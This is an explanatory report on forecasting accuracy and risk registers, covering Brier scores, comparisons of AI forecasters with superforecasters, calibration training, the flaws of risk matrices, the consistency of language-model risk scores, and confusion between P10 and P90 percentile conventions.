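The usual solution is the Brier score. Each forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. If the hospital's assistant gives a 30% chance of lateness and the project is late, the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the project is on time, it scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

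Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of lateness is 30%. An assistant that reports 30% can expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reports 10% to sound reassuring, its expected score rises to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse. Reporting 50% to be cautious also gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest reporting gives the best expected score.

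The score also improves when an assistant correctly separates riskier cases from safer ones. In the earlier example of 100 projects, the assistant that always wrote 30% would score 0.21, while the equally calibrated one that sorted the projects into 10% and 60% risks would score 0.15.

The Brier score depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. Scores of 0.10 and 0.17 on different sets of questions are weak evidence about which forecaster is better, so a fair comparison needs the same questions or a careful adjustment. An overconfident forecaster can also get a good score by being very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Researchers therefore often report calibration error as well. They group the forecasts into bins (0% to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on), measure the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more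 weight to bins with more forecasts.

### Models against expert forecasters

For several years the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of language models. By late 2026 they were no longer clearly ahead on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.102 for the best model, and the superforecasters' score was 0.017 better. Later, in July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked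 above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", and the institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the latest models answered. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the models were being compared with a fixed record of the superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound.

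For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore score very well on these questions by mostly copying the price, but few risks in a company's register have a market price.

Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of the old baseline, because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. On its scoring scale, where zero means a draw, the bots finished 1.25 points behind per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the previous such comparison, in the second quarter of 2025,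 they were 20 points behind.

The summer result was even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to show that they were better. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Combining bots helped only up to a point, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.

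*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter, but the leaderboard is public.

Most of these winners are specialised systems that run several models and many searches for each question. An office assistant is usually a general model with a search tool, and may be weaker. Metaculus's own highest-placed bot in the spring, a general model supplied with news articles, didn't reach the top ten. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that general models were only about six months behind the specialised ones.

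### Does 70% mean 70%?

Tournament rankings measure overall accuracy and don't directly show whether readers can take a percentage at face value. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports both accuracy and calibration error for eight general models. The models answered 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the figure first published for the first quarter. The outcomes were known by the time of the test, but the models could search only material published before July.

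With search, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.17. Without search, it scored about 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. On 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the eight models scored close to the market with search, and the best three did slightly better than it, but all eight did worse without search. The market prices were from the same time as the forecasts, and the models didn't have access to them, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one on ForecastBench, though the sample is small.

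GPT-6 Astra's calibration error was 0.058, so its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate overall, but its calibration error was 0.110. Chance accounts for part of both figures, because the test had only 287 questions and each bin holds a few dozen at most. A rough calculation suggests that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of 0.05 or 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's percentages were therefore about as good as a test of this size could show. Claude Opus 5.5's were probably off by a meaningful amount, which a risk manager couldn't have guessed from the two models' similar accuracy.

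Accuracy also varied widely by subject. The models did best on health questions, with a Brier score of roughly 0.14, and did no better on culture and weather than if they had answered 50% every time. On 76 of the 287 questions, their forecasts were on average worse than a constant 50%, with or without search.

Wang and colleagues read some of the failures and found that the models sometimes trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. The models also applied sound evidence to the wrong case because the topic matched, such as using the production schedule of one coin to make a prediction about another. The hospital's assistant could make the same mistake by using a delay at a different hospital group, or under an older contract, as evidence about this project.

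For a risk register, the bigger limitation is probably that tournament questions are about public events. Models can find news, statistics and official schedules on such events, and the results above show how much they depend on this material. The evidence about an internal project is in emails, contracts and people's heads. A model without access to that evidence may do little better than models did without search.

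Registers also include conditional questions, such as how much the chance of lateness would fall if the hospital group hired a second testing team. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the types that AI systems have not yet shown they can do well. These forecasts are hard to score even in principle, because the group will either hire the team or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

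### Training a model to state honest odds

If developers reward a model only for right answers, training doesn't teach it to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance. They can change this by having the model state a probability with each forecast and basing the reward on the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a forecaster graded by such a rule does best by reporting its true belief. Over many questions, training strengthens the habits that led to well-judged percentages. The model gets a large penalty when a 99% forecast turns out wrong, and it never gets a high reward by always answering 50%.

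This kind of training helps a model use the evidence it has, but can't replace missing evidence. Wang and colleagues tested two models trained by their developers specifically to give calibrated probabilities, StartLux-Decision 27B and JEV 1.13.0. Neither searched for information, and both scored close to what they would have scored by always answering 50%. General models without search weren't much better, so the training didn't cause the poor scores. Calibration training is therefore a poor reason to choose an assistant that can't read the project's files.

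Words need a different kind of training, because someone first has to decide what each word should mean. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used a table based on human readings that defines "likely" as 55% to 70% and "very likely" as 80% to 90%. They asked a model each question ten times, measured how far its answers agreed, and added the matching phrase to each answer. For example, they added "likely" to an answer consistent with about 60% of the others. They then trained the model on these rewritten answers, without using a reward, so that it would choose suitable words on its first attempt.

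Training raised a 13-billion-parameter open model's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means that the model's words match its consistency perfectly and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. Telling the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with a loss of between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

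But a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same false answer ten times, this training teaches it to call that answer "certain". The method makes the model's words reflect its state more accurately, but we can only tell whether that state is a good guide to the world by checking the model's answers against outcomes.

### Putting the organisation's lexicon in the prompt

An organisation with an official lexicon can paste it into the assistant's instructions. None of the studies above tested exactly this, so what follows is inferred from them.

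The lexicon should fix most of the problem with word meanings. The larger models already interpret "likely" much as people do, but the prompt has to specify where this organisation's range begins. With a table in the prompt, the model also doesn't need to use its own values, which are slightly high. The instructions can ban "possible" as a likelihood.

A table that matches percentages to words won't make the estimates any better. If an assistant estimates 30% when it should have estimated 55%, it will look up 30%, find "unlikely", and write an entry that is wrong but follows the house style, which may make readers trust it more. Asking the assistant to be careful doesn't solve this either. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure on a quiz where it got only about 20% of the answers right. The calibration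 error of its words fell from 0.48 to 0.34, which is still very large.

The order of the instructions probably matters, so the assistant should first estimate the percentage from the evidence and then choose the word. If it picks a word and then converts it into a number, the number will have the kind of error that Petridis and colleagues found in their round trips, about 5 points for the best models and far more for the small ones. A suitable instruction is: "Estimate the chance that the project misses the approved go-live date, as a percentage. Then add the matching word from the table in brackets. Do not use 'possible', 'may' or 'could' to express a likelihood." If the table has overlapping categories, like the IPCC's, the instruction should also require the narrowest one that fits. A spreadsheet formula could instead look up the word without making mistakes.

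The percentage has to stay in the register. If estimates are spread evenly over the scale, a reader who sees only an ICD 203 term and assumes the middle of its range will be off by almost 5 percentage points on average. For "likely" and "unlikely", the error can reach 12.5 points.

For each document the assistant reads, the instructions should name the lexicon the writer used, if there was one. Putting the hospital group's table in the prompt doesn't change what the supplier meant by "unlikely".

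An organisation can test in an afternoon, with a few dozen made-up numbers, whether the assistant looks up the right word for each percentage. Testing whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time requires a long record of finished projects. Until the organisation has one, results from public forecasting questions are the best available guide to how far to trust the percentages, although the assistant had much more to read on those questions than it has on the organisation's own projects.

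## Likelihood and impact scores in a risk register

In many registers, the likelihood column accepts only a whole number from 1 to 5. An assistant that estimates a 30% chance of missing the go-live date then has to convert the percentage into a score. Someone multiplies that score by an impact score, and the product determines how high the risk appears on the board's list.

### How the grid works

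A risk matrix divides likelihood and impact into numbered bands, usually from 1 to 5, which makes 25 cells. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the likelihood bands of the UK National Risk Register, the government's list of emergencies that could strike the country.

| Likelihood score | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
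| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

Each boundary on the likelihood scale is five times the one before. The impact scale also has five levels, but they are only ranked, so a "catastrophic" flood is worse than a "significant" one by no fixed amount.

Organisations usually rate a cell by multiplying its row number by its column number. According to *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, a paper on workplace safety, matrix designers then sort the products, from 1 to 25, into groups and colour them red for the highest risks, yellow for those in between and green for the lowest. Other organisations look up the rating in a grid instead. For example, *A European high-capacity 100 MeV-per-nucleon heavy-ion facility for electronics irradiation* (2026) describes the design study for a proposed radiation-testing facility at CERN, the European physics laboratory.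 The facility's designers grade likelihood and impact as low, medium or high and read the severity from a three-by-three grid, where a high impact with a low likelihood is "medium". They judge the impact on performance, schedule and cost separately and use the worst of the three.

The colours in a risk matrix usually indicate how to respond to a risk. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* explains that organisations generally tolerate green risks and refuse red ones. They reduce yellow risks as far as is reasonably practicable before deciding whether to tolerate them.

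Likelihood bands have to suit the risks they sort. The British national bands distinguish finely between rare disasters but give every likelihood above 25% the same score, so the hospital project's 30% chance of lateness scores 5, just as a 95% chance would. If a hospital group used these bands for its projects, most of its risks would probably score 5.

### A lower score for the larger risk

An expected loss is a probability multiplied by a loss. The scores in a risk matrix are only labels for bands of probability and loss, so multiplying them doesn't give an expected loss.

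Suppose a company uses the British likelihood bands and gives an impact score of 3 to any loss between £1m and £10m. Two of its risks are a contract dispute and a ransomware attack.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract dispute | 26% | £1.1m | 5 × 3 = 15 | £0.29m |
| Ransomware attack | 24% | £9m | 4 × 3 = 12 | £2.16m |

The dispute gets the higher score, although the attack's expected loss is about 7.5 times as large. Their likelihoods differ by only two percentage points but fall in different bands, and their losses fall in the same band despite an eightfold difference. The attack's cell alone covers expected losses from £50,000 (5% of £1m) to £2.5m (25% of £10m).

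Both risks are close to the edges of their bands, but multiplication can also misrank risks in the middle of their bands. If likelihood and impact both grow fivefold with each step, one step up on either axis multiplies the expected loss by five, so expected loss depends on the sum of the two scores, not their product. A rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has a sum of 6 and a product of 5. A risk with likelihood 2 and impact 3 has a sum of 5 and a product of 6. The catastrophe therefore has about five times the expected loss but gets the lower score when likelihood and impact are multiplied.

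Scores can also fail to show progress. If the hospital group cut its chance of lateness from 95% to 30%, the likelihood score would stay at 5, but a further cut to 24% would lower it to 4.

### What a matrix can and cannot rank

In a 2008 paper on the mathematical limits of risk matrices, the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it sometimes rates the smaller risk higher.

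The claim that a matrix can be "worse than useless" applies when probability and impact are negatively correlated, so that likelier risks tend to do less damage, according to the project-management blog Eight to Late (2009). For example, suppose a matrix has two bands on each axis, divided at a 50% chance and a £0.5m loss.

- A 40% chance of losing £0.35m is below both divisions and rates as "low". Its expected loss is £140,000.
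- A 65% chance of losing £0.1m is above one division and rates as "medium". Its expected loss is £65,000.
- A 10% chance of losing £0.65m also rates as "medium", and its expected loss is also £65,000.

A manager who trusted the ratings would get both comparisons between "low" and "medium" wrong, while tossing a coin would get one of them right on average.

Eight to Late describes negative correlations between likelihood and impact as quite common, because many situations combine frequent nuisances with rare disasters. That seems right for most registers. A negative correlation only makes it possible for a matrix to do worse than chance, though, and how often real matrices do so depends on where their bands begin and end.

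Cox's minimum requirement for a reliable matrix, called weak consistency, is that every risk in the top colour has a larger expected loss than every risk in the bottom colour. This rules out any matrix in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one, so a yellow cell has to separate them. For example, the dispute and the ransomware attack are in neighbouring cells. If the company coloured 15 red and 12 green, the dispute would be red and the ransomware attack, a much larger risk, would be green. The CERN grid passes the edge test because none of its "high" cells touches a "low" one, but whether all its high risks have larger expected losses than all its low ones depends on the probabilities and costs that the grades stand for.

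A well-designed risk matrix can separate very large risks from very small ones, but it can't reliably rank the ones in between.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Risk matrices have remained popular despite this criticism. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), also critical of them, lists their attractions: they are simple, people understand the traffic-light colours immediately, and they seem proven by decades of use. Supporters recommend them especially when there is little or no data.

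Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, replies that many critics blame the tool for flaws in the method. On this view, judging a matrix in isolation is as bad as trusting a quantitative model without looking at its inputs. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use the grid as a prompt to think through what could happen and what they might do about it. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, the preferred practice is to treat the colours as indicators that assist a decision, although organisations often state them as firm rules.

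The CERN register is an example of this modest use. Its designers, who call it broad rather than deep, use it to separate the risks they must eliminate in the next design phase from those they only need to monitor. They don't assign monetary values to the ratings, and they cover cost risk separately with an uncertainty of 30% to 50% on the estimate.

This defence is convincing for triage. A group sorting sixty risks into "act", "watch" and "drop" can live with a coarse ranking, and anyone who thinks a risk is in the wrong cell can say so in the meeting. The defence doesn't work when a manager sorts the register by score and funds responses from the top down. It is also weaker when an assistant fills in the scores, because the strongest argument for the matrix is the discussion people have while placing the risks. If nobody has that discussion, the organisation gets only the ranking, which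 is the matrix's weakest part.

### Testing matrices on readers

Cox's argument concerns the mathematics of the grid. In two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, Sutherland and colleagues tested whether people understand such grids.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about hypothetical flood risks. Each person saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. Everyone then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks a local council had reduced the most. The average score was 7.6 with the standard matrix, 7.2 with the square cells, 7.8 with the growing cells and 7.2 with the text. Only the matrix with growing cells led to significantly higher scores than the text, and the difference was small.

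The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one below, so the new labels were only a reminder, but they raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4 out of 18. Participants could answer questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another by reading the new labels, but the improvement remained large when the researchers excluded those questions.

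The choice of labels affected scores more than the choice between a matrix and plain text. People who read plain text with the new labels and a separate key averaged 10.9, compared with 10.3 for a standard matrix with the same labels and key, and 7.6 for a standard matrix numbered 1 to 5. When the researchers added some easier questions to the score, people who read matrices scored slightly higher overall than those who read text.

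The new labels also help with the arithmetic. On a scale where both axes grow fivefold with each step, the rare catastrophe from the earlier example scores 1 × 625 = 625 and the lesser risk scores 5 × 25 = 125, so the two risks are in the right order and ratio. The new labels don't help with the dispute and the ransomware attack, because each label still stands for a whole band.

There are a few reasons for caution. Each participant saw only one or two risks at a time, while a real matrix may hold dozens. Fewer than a third of participants in the second experiment had used matrices before, and experienced users may need time to adjust to new labels. More participants preferred the familiar labels (42%) than the new ones (35%). Sutherland and colleagues also acknowledge that a number like 625 could make a rough judgement look precise. Even with the better labels, people got about two questions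 in five wrong.

### Coloured cells

Later experiments looked at colour. *Color and Risk Evaluation* discusses a 2023 paper by Proto, Recchia and colleagues, who ran two randomised studies in which people chose between ways of reducing a risk or stated how much they would pay for a reduction. Participants tended to value a reduction more if it moved a risk from one colour to another. The effect appeared only, or more strongly, among people who were good with numbers. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Which risk should I fix?*, point out that these are the people most likely to use a matrix.

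The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary, but the bias could be expensive. Suppose the hospital group colours every score of 15 or more red and can afford to help only one of two projects. A delay to either would cost £1.5m on average, an impact score of 3. Helping the first project would cut its chance of lateness from 30% to 24%, which saves an expected £90,000 and turns its cell from red to yellow. Helping the second would cut its chance from 90% to 30%, which saves an expected £900,000 but leaves its cell red.

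Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend avoiding colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. Proto and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a matrix that shows staff the level at which they must act. An assistant that produces a register for a board should leave the cells uncoloured unless the board has agreed what action each colour requires.

### Assistants that draft the rows

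Language models are already useful for the written parts of a register. *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant* (Westergård, 2025), a master's thesis at Aalto University, describes an assistant that reads a company's register and supporting documents and suggests changes to fix missing risks, vague descriptions, trivial entries and duplicates, which are common faults in registers. In a trial at Inclus, a risk management company, the assistant proposed merging duplicates, rewording descriptions and adding entries. Staff said in a survey that the register had become more complete, accurate and up to date.

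The assistant also made some things up, so Westergård concluded that a person must approve every change. Another reason for human review was that people who take part in it are more committed to dealing with the risks. The trial took place at a single company that had helped with the project, and it gives more evidence about the register's wording and coverage than about its scores.

Models also seem good at listing hazards. *Application of large language models as decision support tools* (Vella, Senia and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial AI research tool with an experienced occupational physician at an Italian firm that builds electrical networks. Their hazard lists for eight types of job agreed 93% on average. For five of the jobs, from electrician to technical manager, the tool missed exposure to heat, cold and similar conditions. The physician had visited the building sites, which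 may explain the difference.

AI models and specialists may agree that a risk belongs on a list but disagree about how high to rank it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, five models ranked the risks of using AI in a branch of lung medicine. All five included the risk that doctors would lose their skills, but they consistently ranked it below risks such as inaccurate diagnosis. In an earlier survey of specialists, loss of skills had been the highest-rated research priority. This is only weak evidence of a disagreement, because a research priority isn't quite the same as a risk ranking.

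### Model scores against expert scores

*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two human experts on security risk analyses, and three other experts reviewed the results. The humans were more accurate, but the models were faster and their output was easier to act on. Models that could look up the relevant rules made up the least. The work dates from 2023 and early 2024, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

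Two studies from 2026 compared scores directly and found opposite biases. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked five models and 50 technology and security professionals to assess a supplier's security by rating the risk in each of its answers to 18 questions, on a scale from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The models averaged 1.94 and the professionals 3.60.

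The models and the people largely agreed on which answers were more worrying, with a correlation of 0.81. Both gave their highest rating to a software inventory that covered only about 85% of the company's programs (4.3 from the models and 5.5 from the people). Their ratings differed much more for an equipment inventory about 98% complete, which the models rated 1.2 and the people 3.7.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the data do not establish this, because the supplier was fictional and nobody knows the correct scores. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the 32 senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings than the rest. The scale defined only its ends, as "low risk" and "high risk", so a model's 2 and a professional's 4 could represent the same estimate of the chance of a breach.

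Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found the reverse when they studied a cancer clinic's radiotherapy planning software. In their method, a team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number of up to 1,000. Four language models suggested 190 possible failures. After removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, the experts kept 79 that earlier reviews had missed, and scored them without looking at the models' scores.

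| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

The models' final scores were three times the experts', even though their estimates of how often the failures would occur were nearly the same. The experts scored only three of the 79 failures above the high-risk threshold of 125. The models' average score was close to that threshold, so a clinic that relied on their scores would probably have had a much longer list of urgent problems. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the team kept the highest score when models gave the same failure different scores.

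The models scored too low for one set of experts and too high for another, possibly because they take descriptions at face value. The supplier's answers were mostly reassuring, and experienced auditors tend to discount such claims. The radiotherapy entries described things going wrong, but the experts knew which safeguards would catch them. If this is right, an assistant's score depends partly on the tone of the document it has read, so a risk manager can't correct it by always adding or subtracting a point.

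AI and expert scores can agree more closely in a narrow field. *Preliminary Study of Vision-Based Artificial Intelligence Application to Evaluate Occupational Risks* reports nearly perfect agreement between an image-based AI system and experts who rated vineyard hazards from 1 to 10. Hazards visible in a picture may be easier to score than a supplier's account of its own procedures.

Models also come closer to experts when the question has proper units. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked panels of experts simulated by a language model for the probability that someone with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average, which was smaller than the difference between two human panels. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, about 13 points away from the same panel's, but ranked the tasks in the same order.

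*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found a similar result for the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, where language models' estimates stayed within 6% of the experts' on average. Agreement with experts doesn't make the estimates accurate, but two people who write 30% and 35% can see how far apart they are, which they couldn't if they had written scores of 3 and 4.

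### Do the scores repeat?

Human scores are not very repeatable. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a review of safety checks in radiotherapy, cites a study in which experienced assessors' risk priority numbers varied by a factor of ten. Multiplying scores compounds the disagreement, so if two assessors differ by a factor of two on each of three scores, in the same direction, their products differ by a factor of eight.

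There is little direct evidence on whether models give the same register scores each time. Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times in separate conversations and describe the results as consistent, but they report only the averages. More detailed evidence is available for models that score other things.

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) had a model read 11,020 written responses from fans and predict, three times for each, how the fan had rated their experience. Any two runs gave the same score 87% of the time, and almost all the remaining scores differed by a single point. But the predictions matched the fans' actual ratings only 67% of the time.

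A one-point difference matters more in a risk matrix than on a ten-point scale. With an impact of 4, raising the likelihood from 3 to 4 raises the product from 12 to 16, which may turn the cell red. If an assistant changed 13% of its scores between runs, and likelihood and impact varied independently, about a quarter of the rows would have at least one different score the second time. This is only a rough illustration, because the 13% comes from fan ratings rather than risk scores. Impact scores may well be less stable. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), a model that reviewed websites twice was less consistent about how severe the flaws were than about whether they existed.

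Switching to a different model changes scores more than rerunning the same one. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked short written answers and largely agreed on the ranking, but one consistently gave higher marks and another consistently gave lower ones. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of how exposed jobs are to AI, cites work showing that switching from one leading model to another changed both the scores and the conclusions. An organisation that upgrades its assistant in March could therefore find that half the scores in its April register have moved by a point, even though the risks are the same.

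Several agents could score each row, as *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* proposes, with statistical checks for outliers and for systematic differences between viewpoints. This should catch some errors, but agents that run on the same model may agree because they share its tendencies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* raises this possibility about its own simulated experts, whose estimates may have been less diverse than those of real experts.

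A risk manager can test an assistant's repeatability by having it score the same thirty rows five times, in separate conversations, and counting how many rows change colour. The test is worth repeating whenever the model changes.

### What to keep beneath the score

A reader can't recover the original estimate from a score of 15. On the British scale, it could mean a 90% chance of a moderate loss or a 2% chance of a catastrophe. The assistant should therefore record the estimate first, then use a formula to calculate the score from it. For the hospital project, using the bands from the earlier example, the full record might look like this.

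| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Records system goes live after the date in the approved plan |
| Period | From today until the approved go-live date |
| Chance | 30% |
| Consequence if late | Extra cost of £0.4m to £3.0m (80% range), P50 £1.1m |
| Assumptions | Current supplier contract; all the group's hospitals move together; no second testing team |
| Source | Model and version, date, documents read |
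| Score | Likelihood 5 × impact 3 = 15, by formula |

The period matters because the chance of an event grows over time. If a supplier has a 6% chance of failing in any one year, its likelihood score for one year is 4. Over a five-year contract, the chance is about 27% if each year's risk is independent, and the score is 5. If the register doesn't state the period, two people could correctly enter different scores for the same supplier.

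The chance and the consequence also have to describe the same event. Sutherland and colleagues note that both the likelihoods and the impacts in the National Risk Register refer to a reasonable worst case. An assistant could easily pair the 30% chance of any delay with the £3.0m cost of a severe one. The chance of a delay costing more than £3.0m is only 3%, so this pairing would overstate the likelihood tenfold and score it 5 instead of 3.

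The assumptions show when an estimate has gone out of date. If the group signs a new contract with the supplier, anyone can see that the 30% estimate needs review, whereas the score of 15 would probably stay in the register until the next annual review. The model's name helps explain any sudden change in the scores after an upgrade.

If the template has no columns for these fields, most of them can go in the longer record that NIST suggests keeping for each risk. The chance, the date and the cost range should still appear in the description, next to the score, because many readers will never open the longer record.

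## P10, P50 and P90: what the range says and how people get it wrong

The hospital project's record lists a cost range of £0.4m to £3.0m, with a P50 of £1.1m, beneath its score of 15. If the project is late, these three values split the possible extra costs into four bands, with chances of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

The P50 is the median, the value that splits the outcomes in half. On the lognormal curve from the earlier example, the most likely cost is about £0.6m, well below both the P50 and the £1.5m average.

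### The same label at opposite ends

The oil industry usually numbers its percentiles the other way round. In its main rulebook, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), P90 is the low estimate, and the amount recovered should have at least a 90% chance of equalling or exceeding it. P10 is the high estimate, with a 10% chance of being equalled or exceeded.

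| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil (million barrels) | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Usual label for costs and durations | P10 | P50 | P90 |
| Petroleum label | P90 | P50 | P10 |

The petroleum labels suit the people who use them. Someone lending against an oil field wants to know how much oil it is almost sure to produce, and the P90 gives that amount. When engineers estimate reserves with probabilities, the same 90% test defines "proved" reserves.

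Writers in the same industry can use opposite conventions for P10 and P90. Norway's petroleum regulator asks companies to label the low estimate in their forecasts P90. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, analysed the same forecasts with P90 as the high value and explained the switch in a footnote. *Industry Needs Re-Education in Uncertainty Assessment*, a 2015 article in JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, also treats P10 as the low value and says so in brackets.

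A language model's training text almost certainly includes both conventions. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a cautious estimate of the invented field, and it writes "P90: 20 million barrels". A petroleum engineer will read this as a 90% chance of at least 20 million barrels. A cost analyst may read it as a 90% chance of at most 20 million, and conclude that the field is probably poor. If the assistant had given all three values, readers could have identified the convention from their order, but they can't identify it from a P90 alone.

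An assistant can make a less obvious mistake when it combines documents. It might take the P90 volume from a reserves report and the P90 cost from a construction estimate and call the result "the P90 case", which would pair a low volume with a high cost. If the two were independent, the chance of both turning out at least that bad would be 1%, not 10%.

There seem to be no published tests of how often assistants mix up the conventions. Stating the probability in words next to the figure, as in "£3.0m (10% chance of costing more)", avoids the confusion and is short enough to use everywhere. An oil company and a hospital would both read it the same way.

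### What lies outside the range

One outcome in five should fall outside the 80% range between P10 and P90, one in ten on each side, so P10 and P90 are not a minimum and a maximum. Even specialists confuse them. *Mitigating Variability in Uncertainty and Risk?*, a short paper on estimating oil volumes, refers to "the minimum (P90) and the maximum (P10)".

The confusion also affects how people produce ranges. Software project managers often ask for a minimum and maximum effort at a stated confidence level, such as 800 to 1,200 hours with 90% confidence. Jørgensen found that software professionals tend to ignore the confidence level (*The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*). A manager who asks for 90% instead of 80% may therefore get much the same range with a different label.

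A worst case differs from a P90 because it usually comes without a probability. One person's worst case for the hospital project might be a delay with a 10% chance of happening, and another's might be the supplier's bankruptcy. The cost could exceed the P90 of £3.0m, and on the lognormal curve it would be nearly £7m or more for one late project in a hundred. The Orange Book's "worst credible case" could be either figure, depending on what the writer finds credible.

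Many researchers, including Bratvold and colleagues, call a P10 to P90 range an "80% confidence interval", but in statistics the term normally describes how precisely a sample estimates a fixed quantity, such as an average. Suppose the hospital group had records of 100 late projects with an average extra cost of £1.5m and a standard deviation of £1.4m. The 80% confidence interval for the average would be roughly £1.3m to £1.7m, and more records would narrow it further. But the next late project could easily cost an extra £0.5m or £2.5m. On the lognormal curve, only about one late project in eight would have an extra cost within that interval. An assistant that entered the interval as the P10 and P90 would give the decision owner a range far too narrow.

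### Why P90s don't add

Managers often divide a budget into parts, estimate a P10, P50 and P90 for each part, and add up each set of figures to get a range for the total. Adding is correct for averages but usually wrong for percentiles.

Suppose a project has ten parts with independent costs, each following a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The P90 of a normal curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so each part has a P90 of about 12.56, and the ten P90s add up to 125.6.

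The average total is 100. Because the costs are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(10 × 2²), or about 6.3, rather than 20. Its P90 is 100 + 1.28 × 6.3, or about 108.1. A budget of 125.6 would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being too small, although a reader would take the column heading to mean 1 in 10. Nearly every cost would have to run high at once to reach that total, and normally some come in low and offset the high ones.

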